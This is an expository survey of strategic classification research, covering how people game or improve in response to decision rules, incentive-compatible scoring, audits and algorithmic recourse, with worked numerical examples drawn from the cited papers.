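Deciding whom to help is morally harder when the "help" is also a burden. Cook County in Illinois used risk scores to recommend which defendants to supervise before trial, for example by electronic monitoring. Liu, Raji and colleagues estimate that supervision prevented more missed court dates among white defendants than among other defendants at similar risk. Supervising the people who would benefit most would therefore have meant supervising more white defendants. Because the county targeted by risk, it supervised people who benefited less. Liu, Raji and colleagues argue that officials who think riskier defendants deserve more scrutiny should defend that view on moral grounds and not present it as efficiency.

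Even when a tool predicts a better quantity, staff may not use it. In one large pilot study, randomly chosen caseworkers were given a tool that recommended the job programme with the largest estimated benefit for each client, but they largely ignored it. A project at Georgia State University, in which advisers did use student data to guide their work, raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points in a six-year randomized trial. The trial tested the data and the advising together, so it can't show how much of the gain came from better predictions.

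## Whether people improve or only raise their scores

When people change their features in response to a predictor, every optimistic result so far depends on those changes improving the outcome. The zero-error guarantee for causal features assumes that the changes improve it, and lookahead assumes that past records show which changes will improve it. But people may have an easier way to raise their scores without improving the outcome, and the decision-maker may not know which changes help.

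### When a rule can get people to study

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, ask what kinds of effort a decision-maker's rule can bring about. In their model, a person divides a fixed amount of effort among several actions to get the highest possible score. Each action raises one or more features. The decision-maker wants people to take some of these actions and not others, but observes only the features.

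Their main example is a class with a test and homework. A student can study, which raises both marks, or cheat on the test, or copy the homework. Suppose an hour of studying adds 2 points to each mark, while an hour of cheating adds 3 points to the test mark and an hour of copying adds 3 to the homework mark. Studying raises either mark more slowly, but the teacher can still get the student to spend every hour on it. If each mark counts for half of the grade, an hour of studying adds 2 points to the grade and an hour of cheating or copying adds only 1.5. Any weight on the test between one third and two thirds would work. Above two thirds, cheating on the test raises the grade more than studying does.

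Now suppose an hour of studying adds only 1.4 points to each mark. The student can get the same marks by cheating for 28 minutes and copying for 28 minutes, which leaves 4 minutes to raise them further. No weighting of the two marks will make studying worthwhile. Grading on the lower mark won't help either, because any rule that rewards higher marks will favour the student who cheats and copies.

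Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this test works in general. A rule can get people to put all their effort into action j if and only if no cheaper mix of actions produces features at least as good. To check, the decision-maker finds the smallest total effort that would match one unit of action j:

κ = min Σₖ yₖ, subject to Σₖ αₖᵢyₖ ≥ αⱼᵢ for every feature i.

Here yₖ is the nonnegative effort put into action k, and αₖᵢ is how much a unit of that action adds to feature i before any diminishing returns. κ is never above 1, because one unit of action j always matches itself. A suitable rule exists if κ is 1, but no rule that rewards higher features will work if κ is below 1. In the class, κ is 1 when studying adds 2 points to each mark and 0.93 when it adds 1.4.

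They also prove that the decision-maker never needs anything more complicated than a weighted sum of the features. The proof starts with provisional weights, chosen so that no action earns more than 1 per hour and the action the decision-maker wants earns as much as possible. By duality, a standard result in linear programming, the most that action can earn is exactly κ. So when κ is 1, some provisional weights let the wanted action earn 1 an hour while no other action earns more. Adjusting them for diminishing returns gives the final weights. In the class, a provisional weight of 0.25 on each mark would work, since studying then earns 1 an hour and cheating or copying earns 0.75.

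A decision-maker can have a reason to keep features that people can game. Kleinberg and Raghavan describe a restaurant that wants a high rank on a review site. It could pay for good reviews or pay people to check in, but improving the restaurant would bring in more good reviews and more check-ins, so the site may do well to count both.

The theorem assumes that people know the rule and that every hour of effort is equally hard. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends the model to accept-or-reject decisions, a wider range of effort costs, and people who may not fully understand the rule or what causes the outcome. In the class example, if each further hour of an activity is harder than the last, as in the quadratic cost that Shavit and colleagues use, the student spreads their effort in proportion to what each activity adds to the grade. With equal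 weights, only 40% of it goes into studying. A student who wrongly believes that the test counts for 80% of the grade will cheat on it, even if every hour of effort is equally hard.

### Why past records are not enough

The teacher in this example knows that studying leads to learning. Miller and colleagues prove that a decision-maker without such knowledge can't in general get it from past records. They consider any procedure that takes the records and how hard each change is for people to make, and either returns a rule that improves the average outcome or correctly reports that none exists. They show that anyone with such a procedure could use it to find out which of two linked variables causes the other.

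Suppose records show that people who exercise are healthier, and that one of the two directly affects the other. To find out which, a researcher could use the procedure as follows:

1. Make health the outcome.
2. Set the costs so that people can change how much they exercise for free, while changing anything else costs more than any score is worth.
3. See whether the procedure returns a rule. If exercise affects health, some change in exercise would improve health, so the procedure must return one. If health affects exercise, no change in exercise would help, so the procedure must report failure.

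Repeating this for every linked pair would reveal the direction of every link. Researchers generally can't determine these directions from observational records alone, so no procedure can reliably use such records to find rules that lead people to improve.

The proof assumes that some change in a cause always improves its effect on average. Miller and colleagues show that this assumption holds in a broad class of models where each variable is a function of its causes plus independent noise. It can fail, for example, when a feature makes outcomes more variable without changing their average.

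A lender might still find a good rule by luck or from what it already knows about its borrowers. Kleinberg and Raghavan assume that the decision-maker knows which effort is useful. But a decision-maker can be wrong about this. For example, Miller and colleagues cite evidence suggesting that rewarding punctuality is not a good way to make employees more productive, even though it sounds like one.

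### Learning by publishing different rules

Shavit and colleagues reply that a decision-maker doesn't have to rely on past records. Whenever it publishes a rule, people respond, and their outcomes show what the response achieved, so each new rule is also an experiment. Their algorithm for finding the rule with the best outcomes needs one more round than there are visible features:

1. Publish a rule with every weight at zero, so that nobody has a reason to change, and record the average outcome.
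2. For each visible feature in turn, publish a rule with a weight of 1 on that feature and 0 on the rest, and record the average outcome.
3. Subtract the first average from each of the others. Use the differences as the weights, scaled so that the weight vector has length 1.

In the car insurance example, these steps would let the insurer find the weights that produce the best outcomes without observing how defensively its customers drive or knowing what they do to earn a discount. Shavit and colleagues prove that, with enough people in each round, the rule will very probably come within any chosen margin of the best average outcome. Halving the margin doubles the number of people needed per round.

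They acknowledge that forecasts become much less accurate during the experiment. In the example of the university that forecasts results from study and a test score, the naive rule had an error of 0.25, while the three rounds of the experiment would have errors of 2, 1 and 1.25.

The university could instead make small changes to its existing rule. Raising the weight on study from 1 to 1.1 increases the error only to 0.32, and doing the same for the test increases it to 0.38. But the extra weight on study improves the average result by only 0.05, compared with 0.5 in the full experiment. The university would need about a hundred times as many applicants to measure this smaller effect equally well.

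The experiment can also take a long time. With ten features and an outcome that takes four years to observe, eleven rounds in a row would take 44 years. The university could run all the rounds at once on separate groups, but it would then judge similar applicants by different rules. Shavit and colleagues say their methods are best suited to outcomes that arrive quickly, such as short-term creditworthiness.

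Ordinary retraining can sometimes reveal which features affect the outcome, without a planned experiment. *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics* (Bechavod, Ligett and colleagues, 2020) studies a decision-maker that regularly refits a linear regression to all its records so far. Each person spends a limited budget on the feature that raises their score most per unit spent. In the paper's example, a university finds that applicants' school grades and the make of their parents' car both predict success. If it puts weight on the car, families rent expensive cars for the visit day. Cars then predict success less well, so the next refit reduces their weight. If it puts weight on grades, applicants work harder and do better at university, so grades keep their weight.

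Bechavod and colleagues prove that refitting recovers the true effect of any feature that enough people have changed. But refitting may reveal nothing about a feature that nobody changes. Suppose two features have true effects of 1 and 2, everyone starts at zero on both, and each person can raise one of them by 1. If the initial rule gives more weight to the first feature, everyone raises it and gets an outcome of 1. These records fit any weight on the second feature, and a common tie-break, choosing the smallest weights, sets that weight to zero. Everyone then raises the first feature again. The decision-maker forecasts every outcome perfectly but never learns that people could gain twice as much by raising the second feature.

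The solution is to put a large weight on features people have not yet tried changing. If the second feature had a weight of 10, everyone would raise it. The forecasts would be badly wrong at first, predicting 10 for people whose outcome was 2, but the next refit would find the correct weights. Bechavod and colleagues prove that, with this change, the method can recover the effect of every feature.

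Their method works only if people change the features rather than fake them. When students raise an exam score by cheating, their outcomes don't improve, so the records can't show that learning the material would have helped. The method also assumes that no hidden factor affects both the features and the outcome.

Harris and colleagues allow for a hidden factor, such as a student's social background, by treating the published rule as an *instrumental variable*, which changes people's features, affects the outcome only through those features, and is unrelated to people's backgrounds. A rule qualifies if the university chooses it without regard to who is about to apply. The university then estimates how its weights affect applicants' features and outcomes, and divides the effect on outcomes by the effect on features. For example, if more weight on school grades raises those grades by 0.2 points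 and later college grades by 0.1, each extra point in school grades raises college grades by 0.5. If more weight on the SAT raises SAT scores by 50 points but leaves college grades unchanged, SAT scores have no effect on college grades.

Harris and colleagues prove that the estimates become more accurate as more people respond and as the published weights vary more. They also tested the method on their simulated admissions data, in which SAT scores have no effect by design. Over 5,000 rounds, the method's estimate of that effect approached zero, while the ordinary regression's error persisted.

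The method can fail when people's responses change the hidden factor, as when new car owners start driving more carefully, because the rule then affects outcomes in a way that the visible features don't show. But a decision-maker that only wants better outcomes can skip the division and use the estimated effect of its weights on outcomes, which includes any hidden changes.

None of these three papers tests its method on real people responding to a published rule. Their theorems assume that effects are linear and that people understand each new rule and respond to it in the best possible way.

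### When gaming is cheaper

A decision-maker may know exactly which changes help and still be unable to get people to make them. *On classification of strategic agents who can both game and improve* (Ahmadi, Beyhaghi and colleagues, 2022) studies this problem for a lender whose applicants respond as in the basic game, by making the easiest change that gets them a loan.

Suppose the loan is worth 1, and applicants are qualified if their scores for financial skills and card use add up to at least 10. Raising the skills score costs 0.4 per point and is a real improvement. Raising the card score costs 0.2 per point and is gaming, so only a person's original card score counts towards whether they are truly qualified. There are three applicants:

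- Ana has 6 for skills and 5 for card use, so she is already qualified.
- Ben has 4 and 4. He isn't qualified, but he could be if he raised his skills by 2.
- Carl has 6 and 1. He would have to raise his skills by 3, which costs more than the loan is worth to him.

| Lender's rule | Who gets a loan | Wrong decisions | Who improves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total of at least 10 | Ana, and Ben and Carl by gaming | 2 | Nobody |
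| Total of at least 15 | Ana, by gaming | 0 | Nobody |
| Skills of at least 6 | Ana, Carl, and Ben by improving | 1 | Ben |

The first rule is the true definition of a qualified applicant, but it fails because Ben and Carl find gaming easier than improving. The second raises the threshold by 5 points, the most anyone would be willing to fake. Ahmadi and colleagues note that in their linear model this correction makes every decision right but misses the chance to get people to improve.

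The third rule gets Ben to improve but also gives Carl a loan. No rule could do better in this case, because Carl can reach any pair of scores that Ben could reach by becoming qualified, and Carl would still be unqualified. So the lender has to choose between making no mistakes and getting Ben to improve.

Finding the best rule can also be hard for a computer. Ahmadi and colleagues give an algorithm that checks whether any linear rule would classify everyone correctly and lead everyone who can become qualified to do so. If no such rule exists, the lender might look for one that lets it make the most good loans and no bad ones. Ahmadi and colleagues prove that this problem is NP-hard in the linear model, so nobody knows an efficient way to solve it in every case. It becomes manageable if the lender chooses from a fixed list of criteria, but is hard again if the lender will accept a limited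 number of bad loans.

Audits could resolve the lender's conflict. Suppose the lender uses the first rule, checks some of the people it accepts, and cancels the loan of anyone who gamed. Ben can game at a cost of 0.4 or improve at a cost of 0.8, so he will improve if the chance of an audit is above 40%. Carl's gaming costs 0.6, so he gives up at the same audit rate. The lender then makes no mistakes. If it also imposed a penalty of 1 on anyone it caught, it would need to audit only a little over 20% of the people it accepts. The lender could also pay for training. If it covered more than half the cost of improving skills, Ben and Carl would both improve and become qualified.

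Audits cost money, and they show only whether a change was genuine. An employer could confirm that an applicant wrote the software they submitted, but not that writing it made them a better engineer. So a decision-maker that audits people still has to know which changes help.

People may also choose to improve because gaming is less likely to get them accepted. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (Alhanouti and Naghizadeh, 2025) presents a model in which both gaming and improving raise a person's score by a random amount. Improving costs more but tends to raise the score further. Suppose acceptance is worth 1, gaming costs 0.2 and adds between 0 and 10 points, and improving costs 0.4 and adds between 5 and 25, with every value in each range equally likely. People less than 2 points short of the threshold will game, those between 2 and 17 points short will improve, and those further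 away will do nothing. If improving cost 0.9 instead, everyone up to 8 points short would game and nobody would improve.

Alhanouti and Naghizadeh prove that people just below the threshold always game, because they need only a few more points. They also prove, under several conditions on effort and scores, that a firm that anticipates these responses will set a higher threshold than one that doesn't. If improving doesn't take too much effort, the higher threshold leads more people to improve, even though the firm only pursues profit. With the higher threshold, more of the people who were already qualified also game, because some of them now fall below it.

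If the threshold in the example above were raised by 5 points, someone who was 1 point short would now be 6 points short and would improve instead of gaming. But someone who was 15 points short would now be 20 points short and would give up. The benefit of a higher threshold therefore depends on how many people start at each distance from it.

### Promotion and relegation

If learning and cheating raise a single test score equally, and cheating is cheaper, no one-off test can get people to learn. Repeated tests can, because real skills last from one test to the next and faked ones don't. Huang, Alkarmi and Liu (2026), in *Multi-Level Strategic Classification*, work out how much difference this makes. Suppose a unit of skill costs c to acquire, people retain a share γ of it until the next test, and they value a saving at the next test at β times the same saving today. The retained skill saves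 them γc next time, which is worth βγc now, so the net cost of learning is

(1 − βγ)c.

Huang and colleagues prove that people will never choose to learn if the net cost of learning is more than the cost of cheating. If β and γ are both 0.8, the net cost is 36% of c, so people might choose to learn only if learning costs less than about 2.8 times as much as cheating.

They then design a ladder of levels with rising thresholds and rewards. People who reach the next threshold move up, people who fall below their current one move down, and everyone else stays where they are. Being at a higher level may itself improve people's skills, for example because teachers pay more attention to students who have done well. Without this boost, the ladder can sustain skill only up to a limit, because people with more skill lose more of it between tests. With the boost, people can reach any level through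 honest effort alone if the rewards are large enough and cheating is hard enough.

The thresholds that achieve this are the points where the boost exactly replaces what people forget. Suppose people retain 80% of their skill and each level above the first adds 1 point. The threshold for the second level is then 5, because someone with 5 points keeps 4 and gains 1. The threshold for the third is 10, because someone with 10 keeps 8 and gains 2. If the thresholds were lower, people could cheat to reach a higher level and let the boost raise their skill the rest of the way.

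Huang and colleagues also simulated borrowers whose starting scores followed the distribution of FICO credit scores. They assumed all the costs and computed the borrowers' responses. When the cost of improving was 0.8 and the cost of gaming was 0.7, the best design had six levels, and borrowers moved up them by improving. When the costs were 1.5 and 0.4, the net cost of improving was 0.54, so gaming was always the better choice for borrowers. The simulated borrower stopped at the fifth of eight levels without really improving.

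The design that worked in the first case depended on good estimates of how borrowers behave. When the designer overestimated by just 10% the share of skill that borrowers retain, or by 30% how much they value the future, all the borrowers ended up gaming. A 30% underestimate of the effort needed to improve led to gaming in 99% of cases. Errors of the same size in the opposite direction did almost no harm, so a designer who isn't sure should assume that borrowers retain little skill, care little about the future, and find it hard to improve.

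These schemes also require people to plan ahead. In *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers* (Huang, Alkarmi and Liu, 2026), people who think only about the next test always game when gaming takes less effort than improving. If the thresholds rise in small steps, someone who never games can do better in the long run than someone who never improves. If the thresholds are badly chosen, gaming is the best strategy even in the long run, and completely unqualified people reach very high levels.

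## What happens to error rates when people follow a model's advice

In most of the cases so far, people worked out their own response to a rule. A lender that offers recourse tells rejected applicants what to change, so it partly controls where they end up and how accurate its decisions about them will be. Standard methods look for the cheapest change that would reverse the decision. For a person with features x, the advice is to move to

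x′ = the z with the lowest cost c(x, z), subject to f(z) = +1.

A rejected person solves this same problem in the basic game, so the advice also leads people to the threshold. Fokkema and colleagues prove this for any cost function that keeps increasing as a person moves away from x in a straight line.

Some newer methods also look for realistic changes, for example by avoiding combinations of features that few people have. Their advice can move a person past the threshold, but they don't check how likely a good outcome is for someone with the new features. Fokkema and colleagues argue that such methods would therefore keep errors down only by luck.

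### Why errors rise

The main theorem concerns the classifier with the lowest possible error before anyone follows its advice. This classifier accepts people whose chance of a good outcome is at least one half, and the theorem assumes that the chance is exactly one half at the threshold. The classifier stays the same while people respond to its advice.

Suppose that a share q of all people are rejected and follow the advice, and that their average chance of a good outcome was originally a. This average is at most one half, since the classifier would otherwise have accepted some of them. Their contribution to the error is:

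- qa before they move, because the classifier rejects them all and is wrong about those who would have succeeded;
- q/2 after they move, if they truly improve, because the classifier accepts them all and half of them fail;
- q(1 − a) after they move, if their outcomes stay the same, because the classifier accepts them all and is wrong about everyone who was going to fail.

The error therefore rises by q(½ − a) if everyone improves and by q(1 − 2a), twice as much, if nobody does. For the lender in the first section, q was 0.2 and a was 0.4, which gives the increases of 0.02 and 0.04 in that section's table. The result doesn't depend on how hard each change is or on which of the rejected people follow the advice.

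Real classifiers are never perfect, so Fokkema and colleagues also consider one whose threshold is slightly wrong. Suppose the chance of a good outcome at that threshold is within ε of one half. If at least ½ + ε of the people who follow the advice would have failed without it, the error rate can't fall, even if everyone improves. When ε is 0.1, that share is 60%.

They get a similar result for cross-entropy loss. A model forecasts a 50% chance for everyone at the threshold, so its loss on each of them is ln 2, or about 0.69, whether they succeed or fail. The total loss rises if the model's average loss on these people used to be below ln 2. It rises by the same amount whether people improve or only game the model.

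### A case with two groups

Fokkema and colleagues consider two groups of equal size, one with good outcomes and one with bad. Each person has two features, which follow a bell curve centred on (1, 1) in the good group and (−1, −1) in the bad group. In both groups, each feature has a variance of 1, and the covariance between the two is 0.5.

The best classifier accepts everyone whose features add up to at least 0. In the good group this sum has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of √3, or about 1.73. The classifier therefore rejects a person from the good group with probability Φ(−2/1.73) = 0.124, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. By symmetry it wrongly accepts the same share of the bad group, so the overall error is also 0.124, which the paper rounds to 0.1.

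Every rejected person then moves to the nearest point on the threshold. The table shows the results for 1,000 people.

| | Before advice | After, if everyone improves | After, if nobody improves |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with good outcomes | 500 | 688 | 500 |
| Wrongly rejected | 62 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrongly accepted | 62 | 312 | 500 |
| **Total errors** | **124** | **312** | **500** |

The classifier used to reject 500 people and was right about 438 of them. Now it accepts all 500. If they truly improve, 250 of them still fail, in addition to the 62 people the classifier already accepted wrongly. If nobody improves, it accepts everyone and is wrong about half.

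### Experiments with simulated outcomes

Fokkema and colleagues tested ten classifiers on three artificial data sets where they could calculate everyone's true chance of a good outcome. They assumed that changes in features were real improvements. On two of the data sets, every classifier's error rose when people followed its advice. For logistic regression, it rose from 0.13 to 0.32 on one and from 0.14 to 0.35 on the other. When only some people followed the advice, the error rose in proportion to the share who did.

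The third data set has people with good outcomes in an inner circle and people with bad outcomes in a ring around it. The error of most classifiers changed little or rose somewhat, but the error of logistic regression fell from 0.52 to 0.36. Logistic regression divides the data with a straight line, which can't separate a circle from a ring, so at first it did no better than guessing. Many people from the ring then moved to a part of the line inside the inner circle, where good outcomes are likely.

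The researchers also used three real data sets, on credit, census incomes and home equity loans. They couldn't observe what would happen to people who followed the advice, so they set aside most of the records to fit and calibrate a separate boosted-tree model of the outcome. They drew each person's new outcome from that model's forecast for the person's new features.

They compared three ways of finding the advice. Wachter's method minimises the distance a person has to move, Growing Spheres searches in a widening area around them, and CoGS uses a genetic algorithm. The table gives the error before and after advice for some of the classifiers on the census data, where a good outcome is a high income.

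| Classifier | Wachter's method | Growing Spheres | CoGS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.21 → 0.30 | 0.22 → 0.33 | 0.21 → 0.35 |
| Boosted trees | 0.15 → 0.05 | 0.15 → 0.17 | 0.16 → 0.35 |
| Single decision tree | 0.25 → 0.23 | 0.24 → 0.46 | 0.24 → 0.46 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.18 → 0.76 | 0.18 → 0.77 | 0.18 → 0.81 |
| Smallest neural network | 0.16 → 0.27 | 0.16 → 0.25 | 0.16 → 0.28 |

Errors rose in most cases, but the boosted trees made far fewer with Wachter's method. Fokkema and colleagues suggest that exceptions occur when a classifier is not much better than guessing about the people it rejects. That can't explain this exception. About 76% of people in the data have low incomes, and the boosted trees were wrong about only 15% of people overall, so at least 80% of their rejections must have been correct. A likelier reason is that a tree-based model's forecasts change in jumps,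 so the nearest accepted point can be one where a good outcome is much more likely than 50%. The theorem for imperfect classifiers rules this out by assuming a continuous score. The error rose with the other two methods, which sent people to different points.

The credit data are another kind of exception. Only 7% of people in the data have bad outcomes, so a lender that accepted everyone would have an error of 0.07. Logistic regression started with an error of 0.17 because it rejected far too many people, and its error fell to 0.05 once those people followed the advice and were accepted.

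### More errors and more good outcomes

Fokkema and colleagues call recourse harmful whenever it raises the error. They point out that when a borrower gets a loan through recourse and then defaults, both borrower and lender are worse off. They hold this view even though recourse helps some people, because they think it is suitable for wide use only if it is beneficial nearly all the time.

But the error rate is a poor measure of harm when outcomes change. In the example with two groups, if everyone improves, errors and good outcomes both rise by 188. The two increases are always equal under the conditions of the theorem. Before people move, the classifier's errors among them are those who would succeed. After they move, its errors are those who fail, and at the threshold as many people fail as succeed. The number of errors among them therefore equals the number of good outcomes both before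 and after the move.

The lender does not necessarily lose money either. Suppose it earns 1 from each loan that is repaid and loses 1 on each default, so that a threshold of 50% is the most profitable. If everyone improves, 250 of the 500 new borrowers repay and 250 default, so the lender breaks even on them, as it did when it rejected them. If nobody improves, 62 repay and 438 default, and the lender loses 376. The error rises in both cases, but the lender loses money only when people game the model.

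It is less clear whether the advice is good for the borrowers. If everyone improves, 250 people repay a loan they wouldn't otherwise have had, and another 250 default on one. The answer depends on how much damage a default does and how much effort the changes took, and the error rate includes neither.

The experiments don't show that advice improves people's lives. If everyone ended up accepted, the error of 0.30 for logistic regression on the census data means that 70% of people had high incomes after following the advice, compared with 24% before. No real lender's advice could achieve that, but the simulation does because its outcome model treats every correlation in the records as a cause. Even under this generous assumption, about 76% of people would still have had low incomes with naive Bayes, the same share as before.

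*Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (2025) is more favourable to recourse. It models populations of institutions and users that adapt to each other over time, and finds that recourse can lead users to improve fully instead of cheating. However, the institutions that offer recourse in this model can also detect cheating.

### Advice that aims at the outcome

In the example with two groups, errors rise because people stop where they have a 50% chance of success. If the advice took them to a point where 95% succeed, only 25 of the 500 would fail. Together with the 62 existing wrongful acceptances, that makes 87 errors. Any point where more than 87.6% succeed would reduce errors below the original 124. But people would have to move much further, since the average person in the bad group starts 1.4 units from the threshold and would have to go another 1.6 units past it to reach a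 95% chance.

König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2023), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, propose advice of this kind. Their method looks for the cheapest action a that satisfies

P(good outcome after a | what is known about the person) ≥ γ,

where γ is a chosen level of confidence, such as 95%. The condition concerns the outcome itself and doesn't mention the model's decision.

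In their example, a hospital admits visitors without a test certificate if a model predicts that they don't have Covid. Standard recourse might recommend cough drops to a visitor with a cough, which would change the prediction but not whether the visitor is infected. An earlier method, *causal recourse*, accounts for how a change in one feature affects the others, but it is still designed only to change the prediction, so it could produce the same advice. Improvement-focused recourse would recommend vaccination, because that lowers the risk of infection.

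To estimate what an action would achieve, the decision-maker needs to know what causes what. If it knows the full equations that link the features and the outcome, it can tailor the estimate to one person. If it knows only the causal graph, it can estimate the average effect among people who share every feature the action can't affect. With only the graph, the hospital could tell a visitor how well vaccination works for people with the same postal code, but couldn't take the visitor's current symptoms into account.

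Someone who follows the advice also wants to be accepted. König and colleagues prove that a confidence of γ and an acceptance threshold of t guarantee a chance of acceptance of at least

(γ − t) / (1 − t).

If the model is still accurate after people act, its average forecast for them equals their true chance of success, say 95%. With a threshold of 50%, forecasts are at most 50% for the people it rejects and at most 100% for those it accepts, so the average can reach 95% only if the model accepts at least 90% of them. If the average is 75%, this minimum falls to 50%.

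The argument holds only if the model stays accurate after people follow its advice. In the version that uses only the causal graph, the ordinary model stays accurate because the advice changes only causes of the outcome and the method assumes that no unrecorded factor affects both the features and the outcome. In the personalised version, the decision-maker needs a new predictor that also accounts for the person's original features and the action they took.

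König and colleagues tested the method in four simulated settings, including the hospital and a company that hires programmers. Where people could easily game the model, standard advice and causal recourse led to almost no improvement. The company's rejected applicants were told only to polish their GitHub profiles, whereas the new method recommended getting a degree or gaining experience. In a setting where every feature was a cause, causal recourse led to improvement, but only about half of the people who followed it succeeded, because it took them only as far as the threshold.

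The original model usually accepted people who had followed advice from any of the three methods. Other models of similar accuracy, fitted to the same data, often rejected people who had followed the standard advice or causal recourse, but rarely rejected those who had followed the new method. The new method required more effort, averaging over 4 on the study's measure, compared with between 1.3 and 1.8 for the other two.

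These results assume correct causal knowledge, which König and colleagues acknowledge decision-makers rarely have. They also explain why a lender can't simply promise to honour its existing advice. If the advice doesn't lead to improvement, the promise is "a binding commitment to misclassification".

### When advice still works after retraining

A lender that makes no such promise will probably retrain its model once people have followed the advice. It may then make fewer errors, but only by rejecting people who followed its advice. König and colleagues (2025) study when this can happen. They call advice valid if the retrained model accepts everyone whom the original model would accept after following the advice, no matter how much of the new data comes from people who followed it.

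They find that advice can fail in two ways, both involving features that are *effects* of the outcome, as GitHub activity is an effect of being a good programmer. In one, the advice tells people to change an effect. Their example is a secure psychiatric clinic that decides which patients can safely spend a day outside. The clinic adds a long-term score to a score from a short examination of the patient's mood that day, and approves anyone whose total is at least 0. Both scores are higher for safer patients.

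Suppose a patient with a long-term score of −1 learns to give answers that score 1 in the examination. Half of the patients who naturally have these two scores are safe. But the answers don't make this patient any safer, and only 16% of all patients with a long-term score of −1 are safe. Once some patients have followed the advice, fewer than half of those with these two scores are safe. The retrained model therefore rejects them all, including the patients whose answers were genuine.

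Advice to change a real cause can also fail if who receives the advice depends partly on an effect of the outcome. In another example, a company wants to hire qualified programmers, and half of its applicants have a degree. Whether applicants are qualified depends on their degree and their autonomy, which the company can't observe and which is spread evenly from 0 to 1. Applicants with a degree are qualified if their autonomy is above 0.45, and the others if it is above 0.55. Everyone with a degree has an active GitHub profile, but applicants without one have an active profile only if they are qualified.

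The company accepts all applicants with a degree, since 55% of them are qualified. It also accepts applicants without a degree who have an active profile, and rejects the rest, whose autonomy is at most 0.55. If those rejected applicants get a degree, only the ones with autonomy above 0.45 become qualified, which is 18% of them. Suppose they make up a fifth of all applicants with a degree in the new data. The share of qualified applicants with a degree is then

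0.8 × 55% + 0.2 × 18% = 47.6%.

This is below half, so the retrained model rejects everyone with a degree, even those who had one before the advice was given. The degree did help some people, but the company had offered the advice only to people with little autonomy.

König and colleagues prove that advice stays valid if neither the model nor the advice uses effects of the outcome, provided that no unrecorded factor affects both the features and the outcome. But removing effects from the model may make it much less accurate. If the model keeps them, advice that changes only causes stays valid under either of two conditions. One is that the chance factors behind the outcome and its effects are drawn afresh each time, as when the weather influences a patient's mood. The other is that people's features carry as much information about those factors after the change as before, which is true in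 many simple models, including linear ones with additive noise. The programming example meets neither condition, because autonomy doesn't change and an active profile no longer indicates anything about it once an applicant has a degree.

Researchers tested advice about causes and advice about effects in five artificial settings and one based on college admissions data. Each setting had one cause and one effect, and the researchers made the effect easier to change so that standard advice and causal recourse would target it. They simulated people's responses and retrained the model on data in which a third of the records came from people who had followed the advice. In the admissions setting, the acceptance rate fell by nearly 80% for people who had changed the effect. For people who had changed the cause, it stayed the same in all six settings. The experiment shows how badly advice about effects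 can fail, but it doesn't measure how often real systems give such advice.

Advice can also stop working when the model doesn't change. *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition* (2026) considers decisions with a limited number of places, where the score needed for acceptance can rise if many people follow the same advice. Suppose a college admits the top 100 applicants and tells 50 rejected applicants to reach the hundredth applicant's score. If they all do, the college won't have enough places for everyone with that score. *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse* (2025) addresses this problem by designing advice meant to remain valid for a set period while other applicants adapt.

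### Learning from what earlier applicants achieved

A decision-maker that doesn't know the causes can keep track of how people fare after following its advice. Kanamori, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Recourse for Long-Term Improvement*, propose a method that works as follows:

1. The lender draws up a list of profiles that its model accepts, taken from people in its records.
2. When it rejects an applicant, it recommends moving to one of these profiles.
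3. The applicant either follows the advice or doesn't, and is less likely to do so if the change is costly.
4. If the applicant follows it, the lender eventually learns whether they repaid, and updates its estimate of how well that profile works.

The lender chooses the profile with the best combination of estimated success and low cost, after adding a bonus for profiles that few people have tried. Without this bonus, it might keep recommending a fairly good profile and never discover a better one.

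Kanamori and colleagues prove that the average result approaches the best that the list allows as more applicants arrive. The guarantee is weak in practice because it gets worse as the list gets longer. With a list of 200 profiles and 1,000 applicants, as in their main experiments, their formula allows a shortfall of more than 1, even though the largest possible result is 1. The method did much better in the experiments than the guarantee requires. On credit, diabetes and criminal justice data, it led to more improvement than either a standard method or one that checks whether each change looks trustworthy. When the lender knew how hard each change was for people, the advice was about as easy to follow as that of the other methods.

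These tests also simulated the response by giving each person who moved to someone else's profile that other person's recorded outcome, with some noise added. In real use, the lender would learn from what actually happened to people, so it wouldn't need to assume that its old records reveal causes. It would still have to assume that everyone who reaches a profile has the same chance of success, whatever profile they started with.

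The biggest practical problem is delay. Kanamori and colleagues acknowledge that some outcomes take years to observe, which leaves the lender with little to learn from at first. Their method also counts a result as a failure if it hasn't arrived by the time a set number of later applicants have come through, so advice that works slowly could look worse than it is.

### Designing the model and the advice together

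Developers can also choose the model and its advice together. In *Learning Gradient Boosted Decision Trees with Algorithmic Recourse*, Kanamori, Kobayashi and Takagi (2025) train boosted trees so that rejected people have recourse, as *Learning Decision Trees and Forests with Algorithmic Recourse* did for simpler tree models. But guaranteed recourse lets more people move to the threshold, so when the model is close to the most accurate one, Fokkema and colleagues' theorem implies more errors after people respond. These added errors don't show up in the model's accuracy on the original records.

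Avasarala and colleagues instead retrain the model on the simulated results of its own advice until it is stable. The advice depends on the model's weights w, on how costly each action is, and on how a change in one feature carries through to others. With quadratic costs, the best action for everyone is

a = (κ/2) C⁻¹Gw,

where C contains the costs, G the total effect of each action on each feature, and κ sets how strongly people respond. In their loan data, for example, one more unit of education raises income by 0.5, and each unit of income raises savings by 1.5, so the education also raises savings by 0.75. When the researchers ruled out direct changes to savings, savings still changed substantially because of advice about other features.

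The researchers prove that the model becomes stable if people respond weakly enough. A small change in the model then changes the data only slightly, which leads to a smaller change in the next model, until the changes die out. They also prove that the resulting model is close to the best one, within a margin that grows as people respond more strongly.

The guarantee covers almost none of the cases the researchers tested. When they estimated the quantities in their theorem from the data, it guaranteed convergence only for values of κ up to about 0.00000001. In the experiments, full retraining converged within a few rounds on the Taiwanese credit data for every value they tried, up to 15. On the loan data, it converged for small values but failed at 5, 10 and 15, where the researchers needed smaller steps. In all the tests, taking smaller steps produced a model close to the best one found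 by an extensive search.

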